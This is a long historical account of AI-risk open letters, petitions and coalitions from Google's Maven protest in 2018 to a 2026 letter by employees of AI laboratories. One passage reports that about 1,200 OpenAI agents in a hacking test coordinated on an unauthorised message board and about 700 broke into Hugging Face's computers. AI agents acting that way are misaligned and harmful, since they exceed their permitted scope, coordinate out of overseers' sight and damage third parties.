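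Google employees had organised separately that spring against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Their letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had more than 3,100 signatures by early April (Washington Times, 2018) and later more than 4,000 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018). The employees asked Pichai to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Peter Asaro, writing with other academics in support of the employees, cited a report that more than a dozen had resigned.

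Google decided not to renew the Maven contract. In June 2018 Pichai promised that the company would not design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. He said Google would keep working with the military in other areas. The employees had ended Google's involvement in Maven but had not obtained the general ban they wanted.

The promise lasted until 4 February 2025. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika presented the new principles in a blog post, citing "a global competition" for leadership in AI and calling for work that "supports national security". Google had written the promise itself and could delete it without anyone's consent, whereas a law or a binding labour agreement would have given the employees of 2018 something to enforce.

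In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that on the day the company signed, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse. That was far fewer than in 2018, although Google's parent company had more than doubled its workforce since then. Employees may have cared less, but they also had more to fear, since Google fired dozens of people in 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with Israel. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed the request openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

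It is hard to tell whether DeepMind has broken its 2018 pledge. Under the contract, the system "is not intended for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. The protesting employees argued that Google could not find out how the Pentagon used its models on classified work. If they are right, outsiders have no practical way to check whether the pledge has been kept, and DeepMind may not have one either.

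In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside the company and recalls Hassabis insisting that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people.

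### The pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more powerful GPT-4 in March 2023, and other companies hurried to catch up. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens by quoting the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and then says that nobody is doing so. The letter is dated 22 March, but the institute published it on 28 March.

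Signatories of the 2023 petition to pause AI training asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a pause. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

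Bengio, Musk, Stuart Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause on AI development. So did two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, according to the forum post *FLI open letter*. The institute had approached hundreds of experts privately before publication. It was less careful with the public list, which included LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, though neither had signed. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the institute then began to verify new names.

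### What the early signatories thought

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They wrote their paper, *Why They're Worried*, for a university course, and it was not peer-reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 (26 per cent) contributed. The students spoke to 21 of them, and the other 16 answered one of two questionnaires, partly by rating statements about the letter and about AI from 1 to 5.

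Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and no interviewee was strongly confident that it was realistic. They were more divided on whether it was a good idea. Struckman and Kupiec give no number, but write that "more than a few" thought the pause unrealistic or the wrong step. Others wanted it, including Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience and called it "a particularly wise decision" to step back.

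Most had signed for publicity. Some hoped to alert regulators or the public, while Reiner thought the letter gave cautious companies "some cover". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, disagreed with the letter's request and the reasons for it but expected the famous names to have an effect. Moshe Vardi, who had also signed the research letter of 2015, "disagreed with almost every line" of this one but valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

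Most respondents also did not share the fear of catastrophe that had led the institute to write the letter. They talked about false information, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. But they agreed that AI companies were moving too fast and that governments had to regulate them in some way.

The 37 respondents chose to take part, so they cannot represent the more than 50,000 people who, according to the students, signed within two months. They also answered after weeks of public criticism, when no laboratory had announced a pause, so some may have remembered expecting less than they had. Even so, the replies make it hard to treat the signatories as a movement for a pause. Many got the attention they wanted when newspapers covered the letter, so they had little reason to organise when the six months ran out.

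### Critics who worried about present harms

The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected to the letter within days. In a statement published by the research institute Gebru had founded (DAIR, 2023), they supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they argued that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and drew attention to imagined future systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

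Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter asserted a set of priorities that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that, because GPT-4 was the most powerful model, pausing work on stronger models would hold back OpenAI while signatories' own firms caught up.

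The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the institute wanted to stop only a small number of projects and leave other AI research and existing products alone. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. The letter also mentions propaganda and job losses, and Struckman and Kupiec's interviews show that many signatories cared more about such problems than about extinction.

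Even if the signatories cared about present harms, their critics could still be right that talk of catastrophe makes other people neglect them. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about AI's threat to human survival became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. This weakens the critics' case about the public, but legislators and funders have limited time and money and may still have to choose between the two.

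The institute tried to bring the two concerns together. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter asking for three US policies to address, in the words of its title, "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". Other technologists rejected the talk of extinction. In July 2023, *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'* (Taylor, 2023) reported that more than 1,370 people had signed a letter from BCS, a British professional body for computing, that called AI "a force for good".

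### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its statement on 30 May 2023. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a one-sentence text. It says in 22 words that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice this fear by showing how many others shared it.

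Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Daniela Amodei, all senior figures at companies building the most powerful systems, signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. None of them had signed the pause letter, which Altman had criticised for lacking "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. Hinton, who had recently left Google so that he could speak freely, also signed the statement. Musk and Wozniak did not, nor did anyone from Meta.

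In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, the journalist Meyer (2023) reports two reasons that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave for the wording: a longer text could have obscured the main message, and people "might object to small details". Hendrycks hoped that others would then think about policy. Meyer suspected that company leaders liked the sentence because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting their options.

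Both accounts can be true. The statement did not call for a halt, which made it easy for critics of AI companies to sign and safe for the heads of those companies. A halt would have required the company heads' cooperation, but the statement gained their support only because it left out that request.

It may still have changed what politicians were willing to discuss. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, days after President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. By then, AI companies' own leaders had publicly described the risk, which made it harder to dismiss as science fiction. Political attention did not last, and President Trump rescinded the order soon after taking office in January 2025.

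### Signing a pause and continuing to train

Musk looks like the clearest case of defection from the pause letter. He registered an AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, before the letter appeared, and announced it in July. He said then that he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so he would build his own.

The case that Musk and Mostaque broke with the letter is weaker if judged by its exact demand, a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Musk's company xAI introduced its first model, Grok, in November 2023, after six months had passed, and by the company's own tests it was less capable than GPT-4. Stability AI released language models in April 2023, but they were far smaller than GPT-4, so Mostaque could also claim to have respected the limit. Musk had still entered what the letter called an "out-of-control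 race".

Demanding that everyone stop is also different from promising to stop alone. Suppose two laboratories each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each laboratory prefers a joint pause to a race, so its head can sincerely ask for a joint pause and still keep training while the rival does. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable because a laboratory could gain 4 instead of 3 by cheating. Like the nuclear freeze, an AI pause depended on rivals stopping together.

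In May 2023, during the six-month pause that the letter had requested, Google said it was training a new model called Gemini. Some DeepMind researchers had signed the letter, but they had no power to stop the work. OpenAI may have come closer to a pause without agreeing to one. Altman said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he gave no sign that the letter was the reason.

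Whether signatories had acted on the extinction statement was even harder to check. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all trained more powerful models after their leaders signed it, but each could say it was treating the risk as a priority because it was also spending money on safety. A proposed law offered a better test, because supporting or opposing it required a definite choice.

### The fight over SB 1047

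In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. Its sponsors included Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The Center had earlier gathered signatures for a statement by leaving policy out of it, but was now asking legislators for a particular policy.

The final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state could have sued developers who violated these requirements.

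| Who | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Position on SB 1047 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Russell | Signed | Signed | For | The bill was the least that effective regulation required |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | For | The same; he wrote to the governor with Bengio and Russell |
| Musk | Signed | Did not sign | For, calling it "a tough call" | Governments regulate other products that may endanger the public |
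| Anthropic | Leaders did not sign | Leaders signed | Cautiously favourable after amendments | The benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| OpenAI | Altman did not sign | Altman signed | Against | The federal government should set the rules, and a state law might drive talent away |
| Google | Hassabis did not sign | Hassabis signed | Against | Costs and legal risks for developers |
| LeCun, at Meta | Did not sign | Did not sign | Against | Lawmakers should regulate uses of AI, not research and development |

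Wiener replied to OpenAI that leaving California would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company doing business there. He agreed that Congress was a better place to make such rules but doubted that it would act.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected for a different reason. She argued that if developers were responsible for what others did with their models, companies would stop publishing models that universities and small firms could adapt. In August Wiener accepted amendments that exempted people who spent less than $10 million on adapting a model, dropped a proposed new agency, and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, became more supportive of the bill. After Wiener accepted the amendments, OpenAI announced that it opposed the bill.

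Commercial interest explains some of this pattern. Companies facing new costs opposed the bill, while Hinton no longer had an employer to protect. But the bill would also have covered Anthropic and probably xAI, and Li was concerned for people who could not afford to train such models. Among the people and companies in the table, those who had signed both 2023 texts supported the bill, those who had signed only the extinction statement were divided, and LeCun, who had signed neither, opposed it. This is roughly consistent with signing the pause letter being a better sign of willingness to accept limits than signing the extinction statement, though seven prominent cases cannot establish it.

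Some of the companies' employees disagreed with their managers. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter supporting the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but then opposed it when legislators proposed it.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people used the models. A year later he signed a narrower law by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The conflict over the bill had separated Bengio, Hinton and Russell from the companies, but they kept campaigning and signed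 a further statement in 2025.

### The right to warn

Kokotajlo and Saunders had also signed a letter in June 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It had only 13 signatories, all current or former employees of AI companies. Eleven were from OpenAI, including four who still worked there and signed anonymously. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter but did not sign it.

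The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments had no effective oversight, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Ordinary protection for whistleblowers was not enough, because it mostly covers illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
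- to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to support open criticism, provided that trade secrets stay protected
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

Weeks earlier, the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo had refused although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise before the letter appeared.

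These 13 people had more to lose than most signatories of the earlier letters. They had also worked together, and their demands concerned a problem they had all faced, so they could cooperate without agreeing on how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe.

Several of the 13 people who signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024 stayed active. Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee that September, on the same panel as Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised the pause letter for neglecting present harms. Kokotajlo founded a small forecasting organisation, the AI Futures Project. Californian legislators included whistleblower protection in SB 53, but it mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks, which leaves out many of the colleagues the 13 had asked to have protected.

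## Wider coalitions on AI, 2025 to June 2026

Politicians' interest in the dangers of AI fell in early 2025. Britain had called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France called its Paris meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. About 60 countries signed a closing declaration that said little about catastrophes. The United States and Britain did not sign, but Britain's complaint was that the declaration did too little about national security. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

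The organisers of the earlier letters looked for new audiences. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement, co-wrote a paper for security strategists. He argued that rival states would threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, turned to voters, churches and politicians of both parties. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) recalled that Silicon Valley had not heeded the pause letter. That gave the institute a reason to stop appealing to companies whatever governments did, so the Paris summit may not have been the main reason for the change.

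### A deadline without a list

On 22 September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly. The call urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable "red lines", or bans on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow in any circumstances. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised it with a research centre at Berkeley that Stuart Russell had founded.

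About 200 politicians and scientists signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch, and the organisers later counted more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) stressed that support had spread from AI scientists to leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy. The signatories included former presidents of Colombia, Ireland and Peru. Several people building advanced AI also signed, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company.

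The organisers made this easier by leaving the red lines undefined. On their website they suggest examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and banning systems that copy or greatly improve themselves without permission, but they say the campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. An engineer who accepted the first example and rejected the second could therefore sign.

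The organisers then tried to fill in the list. Over six months, they held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. They report that the same six dangers came up "independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. All six are also among the examples on the campaign's website, so participants may have been responding to its suggestions.

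The organisers hoped that governments would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026. They held a meeting in Delhi during the summit but report no endorsement. In June 2026 governments had six months left to meet the deadline. If they miss it, the demand will have failed without any signatory breaking a promise.

### What Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This was milder than the pause letter because it left existing AI and most new models alone. But it was also more radical, because the ban might never end, while the pause was to last at least six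 months.

Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* counted more than 800 signatories at the launch of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, and a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000. One page of the statement gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters appears to give 134,015, probably because the two figures date from different months. Most signatories were members of the public, so the totals are weak evidence of expert opinion.

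Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, were both among the first ten signatories. Bannon had long attacked technology companies for wanting to replace ordinary people with machines, while Rice had spent her career in diplomacy and security. The organisers introduced the demand with a list of fears that covered both their concerns, including lost jobs, lost freedom, threats to national security and human extinction. They also wrote that AI tools could bring health and prosperity, so signatories didn't have to oppose AI in general. Nineteenth-century campaigners for pure food also had different reasons for supporting the same measures.

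Signatories did not have to agree on whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the October launch, quotes several of them. (The institute's website now dates the release to March 2026.) Yoshua Bengio discussed how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Russell denied that the proposal was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". A prohibition with conditions for lifting it suited all three, because Bengio could expect researchers to meet the conditions one day and Moore could hope that they never would.

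The institute also published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone who was undecided as an opponent. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence, although few respondents are likely to have thought much about the question before.

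No separate organisation grew out of the October statement. The Future of Life Institute already had staff and money, and it repeated the demand in the declaration it organised the following March.

### Who signed again

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei first among its signatories. Hinton and Bengio also signed the October superintelligence statement, but the three company heads did not. The first ten names on the October statement were Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the former congressman Joe Crowley. Of these ten, only Bengio, Hinton and Russell were among the first 50 names on the 2023 list.

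| Signatory of the 2023 statement | Signed in October 2025? | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, retired from Google | Yes | Had warned since 2023 that people might lose control of AI |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Yes | Researchers must learn to design AI that cannot harm people, and the public needs more say |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Yes | Developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction, so they should have to meet safety requirements |
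| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No | Has said that he would slow down if he could |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No | Has said that he wishes there were more time |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No | Silent at the launch; has called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company" |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI, later Microsoft | No | Announced in November 2025 a team to build superintelligence that stays under human control |

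OpenAI researcher Leo Gao signed the October statement, but his chief executive, Sam Altman, did not. Harrison Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed*, found Altman's silence striking because he had signed earlier warnings. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, did not sign either. The forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had no good reason not to sign, because what they had said publicly was close to what the statement proposed. It also calls their insistence that rivals would never coordinate "an awfully convenient belief".

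Their position could still be sincere. In the earlier example of two laboratories, each head prefers a joint pause to a race but loses by stopping alone. That is a reason to keep training, but not a reason to refuse to sign. A law that stopped every laboratory would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone, and neither Hassabis nor Amodei would have lost a lead over a rival by signing. They may have doubted that a ban would reach China, or been unwilling to endorse a legal prohibition on something their investors expected them to build.

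More of the 2023 signatories joined the red lines call. At least 13 of the first 50 people listed on the extinction statement signed the call, including Hendrycks, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. Company employees could sign it without knowing which limits governments would choose, whereas the October statement named what some of their employers were trying to build.

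### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House earlier in 2025, called the October statement counterproductive. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, describes the argument that followed.

Ball mainly argued that people had signed a goal because it sounded good, and would not have signed any policy that could achieve it. If one country banned superintelligence, developers elsewhere could still build it, so a ban would have to be global. He thought this would require a worldwide authority with almost unchecked power, which could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed with Ball and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

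Ball also objected to the conditions for lifting the ban. He did not see how existing research could continue if developers had to establish safety first. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply rejected superintelligence for ever. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, who assumed that the organisers had included the conditions to win over people like Ball.

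The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people can first tell one another that they share a goal and work out a policy afterwards. He also asked why even the policy Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark noted that reformers had demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws were far easier to carry out. Another critic of Ball's argument, Simeon Campos, pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without putting all power in one place.

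Mowshowitz added that Ball and Krishnan did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they were right, a reasonable ban would hardly affect AI development in the meantime. He also conceded that nobody could prove a superintelligence safe. Developers could only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other technologies.

These replies answer the charge that people should never sign a demand without a finished policy. Few petitions would pass that test, and the antislavery petitioners did not draft statutes. It is harder to turn the demand into a regulation, because the signatories defined superintelligence by what it can do, and a regulator needs a rule that applies before anyone has built it. California's SB 1047 had used computing power as a substitute for capability. A similar limit could stop a large but harmless scientific model and miss a dangerous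 system that used a more efficient method and so needed less computing power. The signatories would have to agree where to set the limit, and Moore and Bengio might well disagree about that.

The conditions for lifting the ban raise the same difficulty. AI researchers have argued about catastrophic risk for years, so people might be able to deny that a "broad scientific consensus" exists by pointing to a few prominent dissenters. The statement does not specify who would decide whether there is a consensus.

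### Trade unions and religious conservatives

The Future of Life Institute then organised a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March. It sets out 33 principles, one of which repeats the October demand almost word for word. Hardin (2026), a member of the institute's staff, reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that participants wrote the declaration at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it.

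The supporting organisations included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions. They also included the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Individual supporters included Bannon, Rice, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals.

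The declaration brought these groups together by describing one threat, a "race to replace" human beings. Unions could take this to mean workers losing their jobs, while religious conservatives could take it to mean machines replacing parents, friends and pastors. The declaration also includes principles for each group. It calls for the public to share in AI's economic benefits and for democratic control over changes to work. It also calls for the protection of families and faith communities and opposes legal personhood for AI. Both sides wanted to stop companies from exploiting children, a cause that had brought several bereaved parents into the coalition.

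Each added clause would normally drive some signatories away, as in the invented example at the start of this history, but a bargain can attract them instead. Suppose a union gains 5 from a clause on jobs and loses 1 by having to defend a clause on religion to its members, while a church gains 5 from the religion clause and loses 1 from the jobs clause. Each gains 4 from a text with both clauses, whereas a text with only one would lose either the union or the church. But if the union had to accept six unwelcome clauses to get the one it wanted, it would do better not to sign. The workshops gave participants a chance to remove such clauses before anyone had to refuse in public.

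The Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to control their own data, signed but noted that the provisions on legal liability and competition would "need elaboration". Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Hermann Muller had similarly signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto with reservations.

At least six of the first ten people on the October list also endorsed the March declaration: Bengio, Russell, Branson, Bannon, Beck and Rice. This is early evidence that the coalition could act together again, though only five months had passed and the same institute had approached them. Some supporters had a much longer history with such statements. Moshe Vardi, the computer scientist who had disagreed with nearly every line of the pause letter, endorsed the declaration, as did David Krueger, who had suggested the one-sentence format of the extinction statement. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation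 of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists had founded, also endorsed it.

Hundreds of smaller organisations added their names later. The published list includes some of them twice, so its length overstates the number.

The declaration's website invites visitors to join the mailing list for Protect What's Human, a campaign the Future of Life Institute had launched in February. The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on it and started with advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The month of the declaration, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI.

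The Future of Life Institute's own poll asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements (*New Poll*, 2026). The institute reports on the declaration's website that 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was proven safe. A forced choice tends to produce clear majorities, and it does not show whether people would vote for a candidate who agreed with them.

### Votes on state AI laws

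The dispute over federal pre-emption is a harder test of unity between left and right. Under pre-emption, Congress stops the states from enforcing their own laws on a subject. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules. Opponents replied that Congress had passed no general AI law, so overriding the states would leave most AI without specific rules.

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill, which also contained his tax cuts. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Only two Republicans voted against it, along with every Democrat who voted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted against the bill if she had.

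Bannon and his allies campaigned against the AI provision in the Senate, as did child-safety groups, trade unions and many Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter ban with Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter, then abandoned the compromise after critics attacked it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Later that day Republicans passed the rest of the bill, again without any Democratic votes.

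The 99 senators agreed less than their vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clear he had lost. Blackburn wanted to protect the voices of Nashville musicians, governors were defending their own powers, and few senators spoke about superintelligence. Still, most Republicans had accepted pre-emption when it came with tax cuts, and rejected it when they voted on it alone, because they could then oppose AI companies without opposing the rest of their party's programme.

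These votes took place more than three months before the superintelligence statement, so the statement cannot have caused them. The campaign may have helped the statement by showing people on the left and right that they could work together on AI.

That autumn, Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. They dropped the idea in early December after objections from both parties. In an executive order on 11 December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Bannon criticised the order, although he supported Trump. Later that month, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models.

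Bannon responded differently from the antiwar Democrats, who stopped marching once their own party held the presidency. He saw the technology companies as the opponent, and they were still there after Trump won. Three months after the order, he signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside unions and former Democratic officials.

That declaration does not address whether Congress or the states should regulate AI. Trump's order also directed officials to draft a national law that would override many state rules, but not those protecting children. If Congress took up such a law, religious conservatives who cared most about children might accept it while unions kept fighting for state rules on employment. So far the coalition has agreed on what to block, and Congress has not made the coalition's members choose between rival laws. Congress also has not voted on a ban on superintelligence, the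 demand that Bannon and Rice both signed.

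## The AI employees' letter and the dispute over Anthropic, July to December 2026

The Pro-Human AI Declaration drew most of its support from outside the AI industry. In July 2026, more than a thousand people inside the industry signed a letter asking the United States government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it. Less than four months later, the Center for AI Safety, whose extinction statement he had also signed, publicly declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

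### A request from inside the companies

In mid-July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack.

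The employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, after the breach had become public, but the text does not mention the breach. The signatories worried that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI systems' abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them. They wrote that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. Their one request was that the government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for setting a deliberate pace.

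The breach may have persuaded some people to sign, but it cannot explain the whole letter, since the employees' stated concern was broader. The site listed 1,171 names soon after the launch. By 2 August it listed 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Nearly nine in ten of those people had therefore signed by the launch or soon after it, so the organisers must have done most of their recruiting in private.

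The signatories included senior people from rival companies, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders. Amodei signed, but neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appears among the leading names. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had thought his pseudonym would be "cooler".

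Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Andrew Trask's count of signatories at the three companies with the most names. Trask found 546 at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of the staff he found on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google (1.9 per cent). Anthropic had about a fifth of the three companies' employees but half of these signatories. The low percentages are weak evidence of opposition, because many employees may never have seen the letter. Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's xAI, conspicuously absent.

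OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. OpenAI added that the world would need to slow AI development "at some point in the future", which did not commit the company to anything in 2026. Its endorsement also shows that this letter was much safer to sign than the one 13 current and former employees signed in 2024. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the 2026 letter, so an engineer at the company took little risk by signing it too.

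### Why so many could sign

Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, attributes the breadth of its support to three choices. The signatories asked for preparations to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to slow it yet. They wrote of "pacing" and avoided words such as "pause" and "shutdown". They also left out the most extreme dangers, so someone who doubted that AI could cause human extinction could still sign.

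The personal comments on the site confirm that people signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had also signed the superintelligence statement, called the world "locked in a deadly race" and wanted companies and countries to slow down together. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote only of a "possible need" for coordination, and hoped that laboratories would start designing it before the government got involved. Laura Weidinger of Google began with the condition that AI might prove as important as electricity. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, a foreign national, thought American support was essential to the liberties of the free world.

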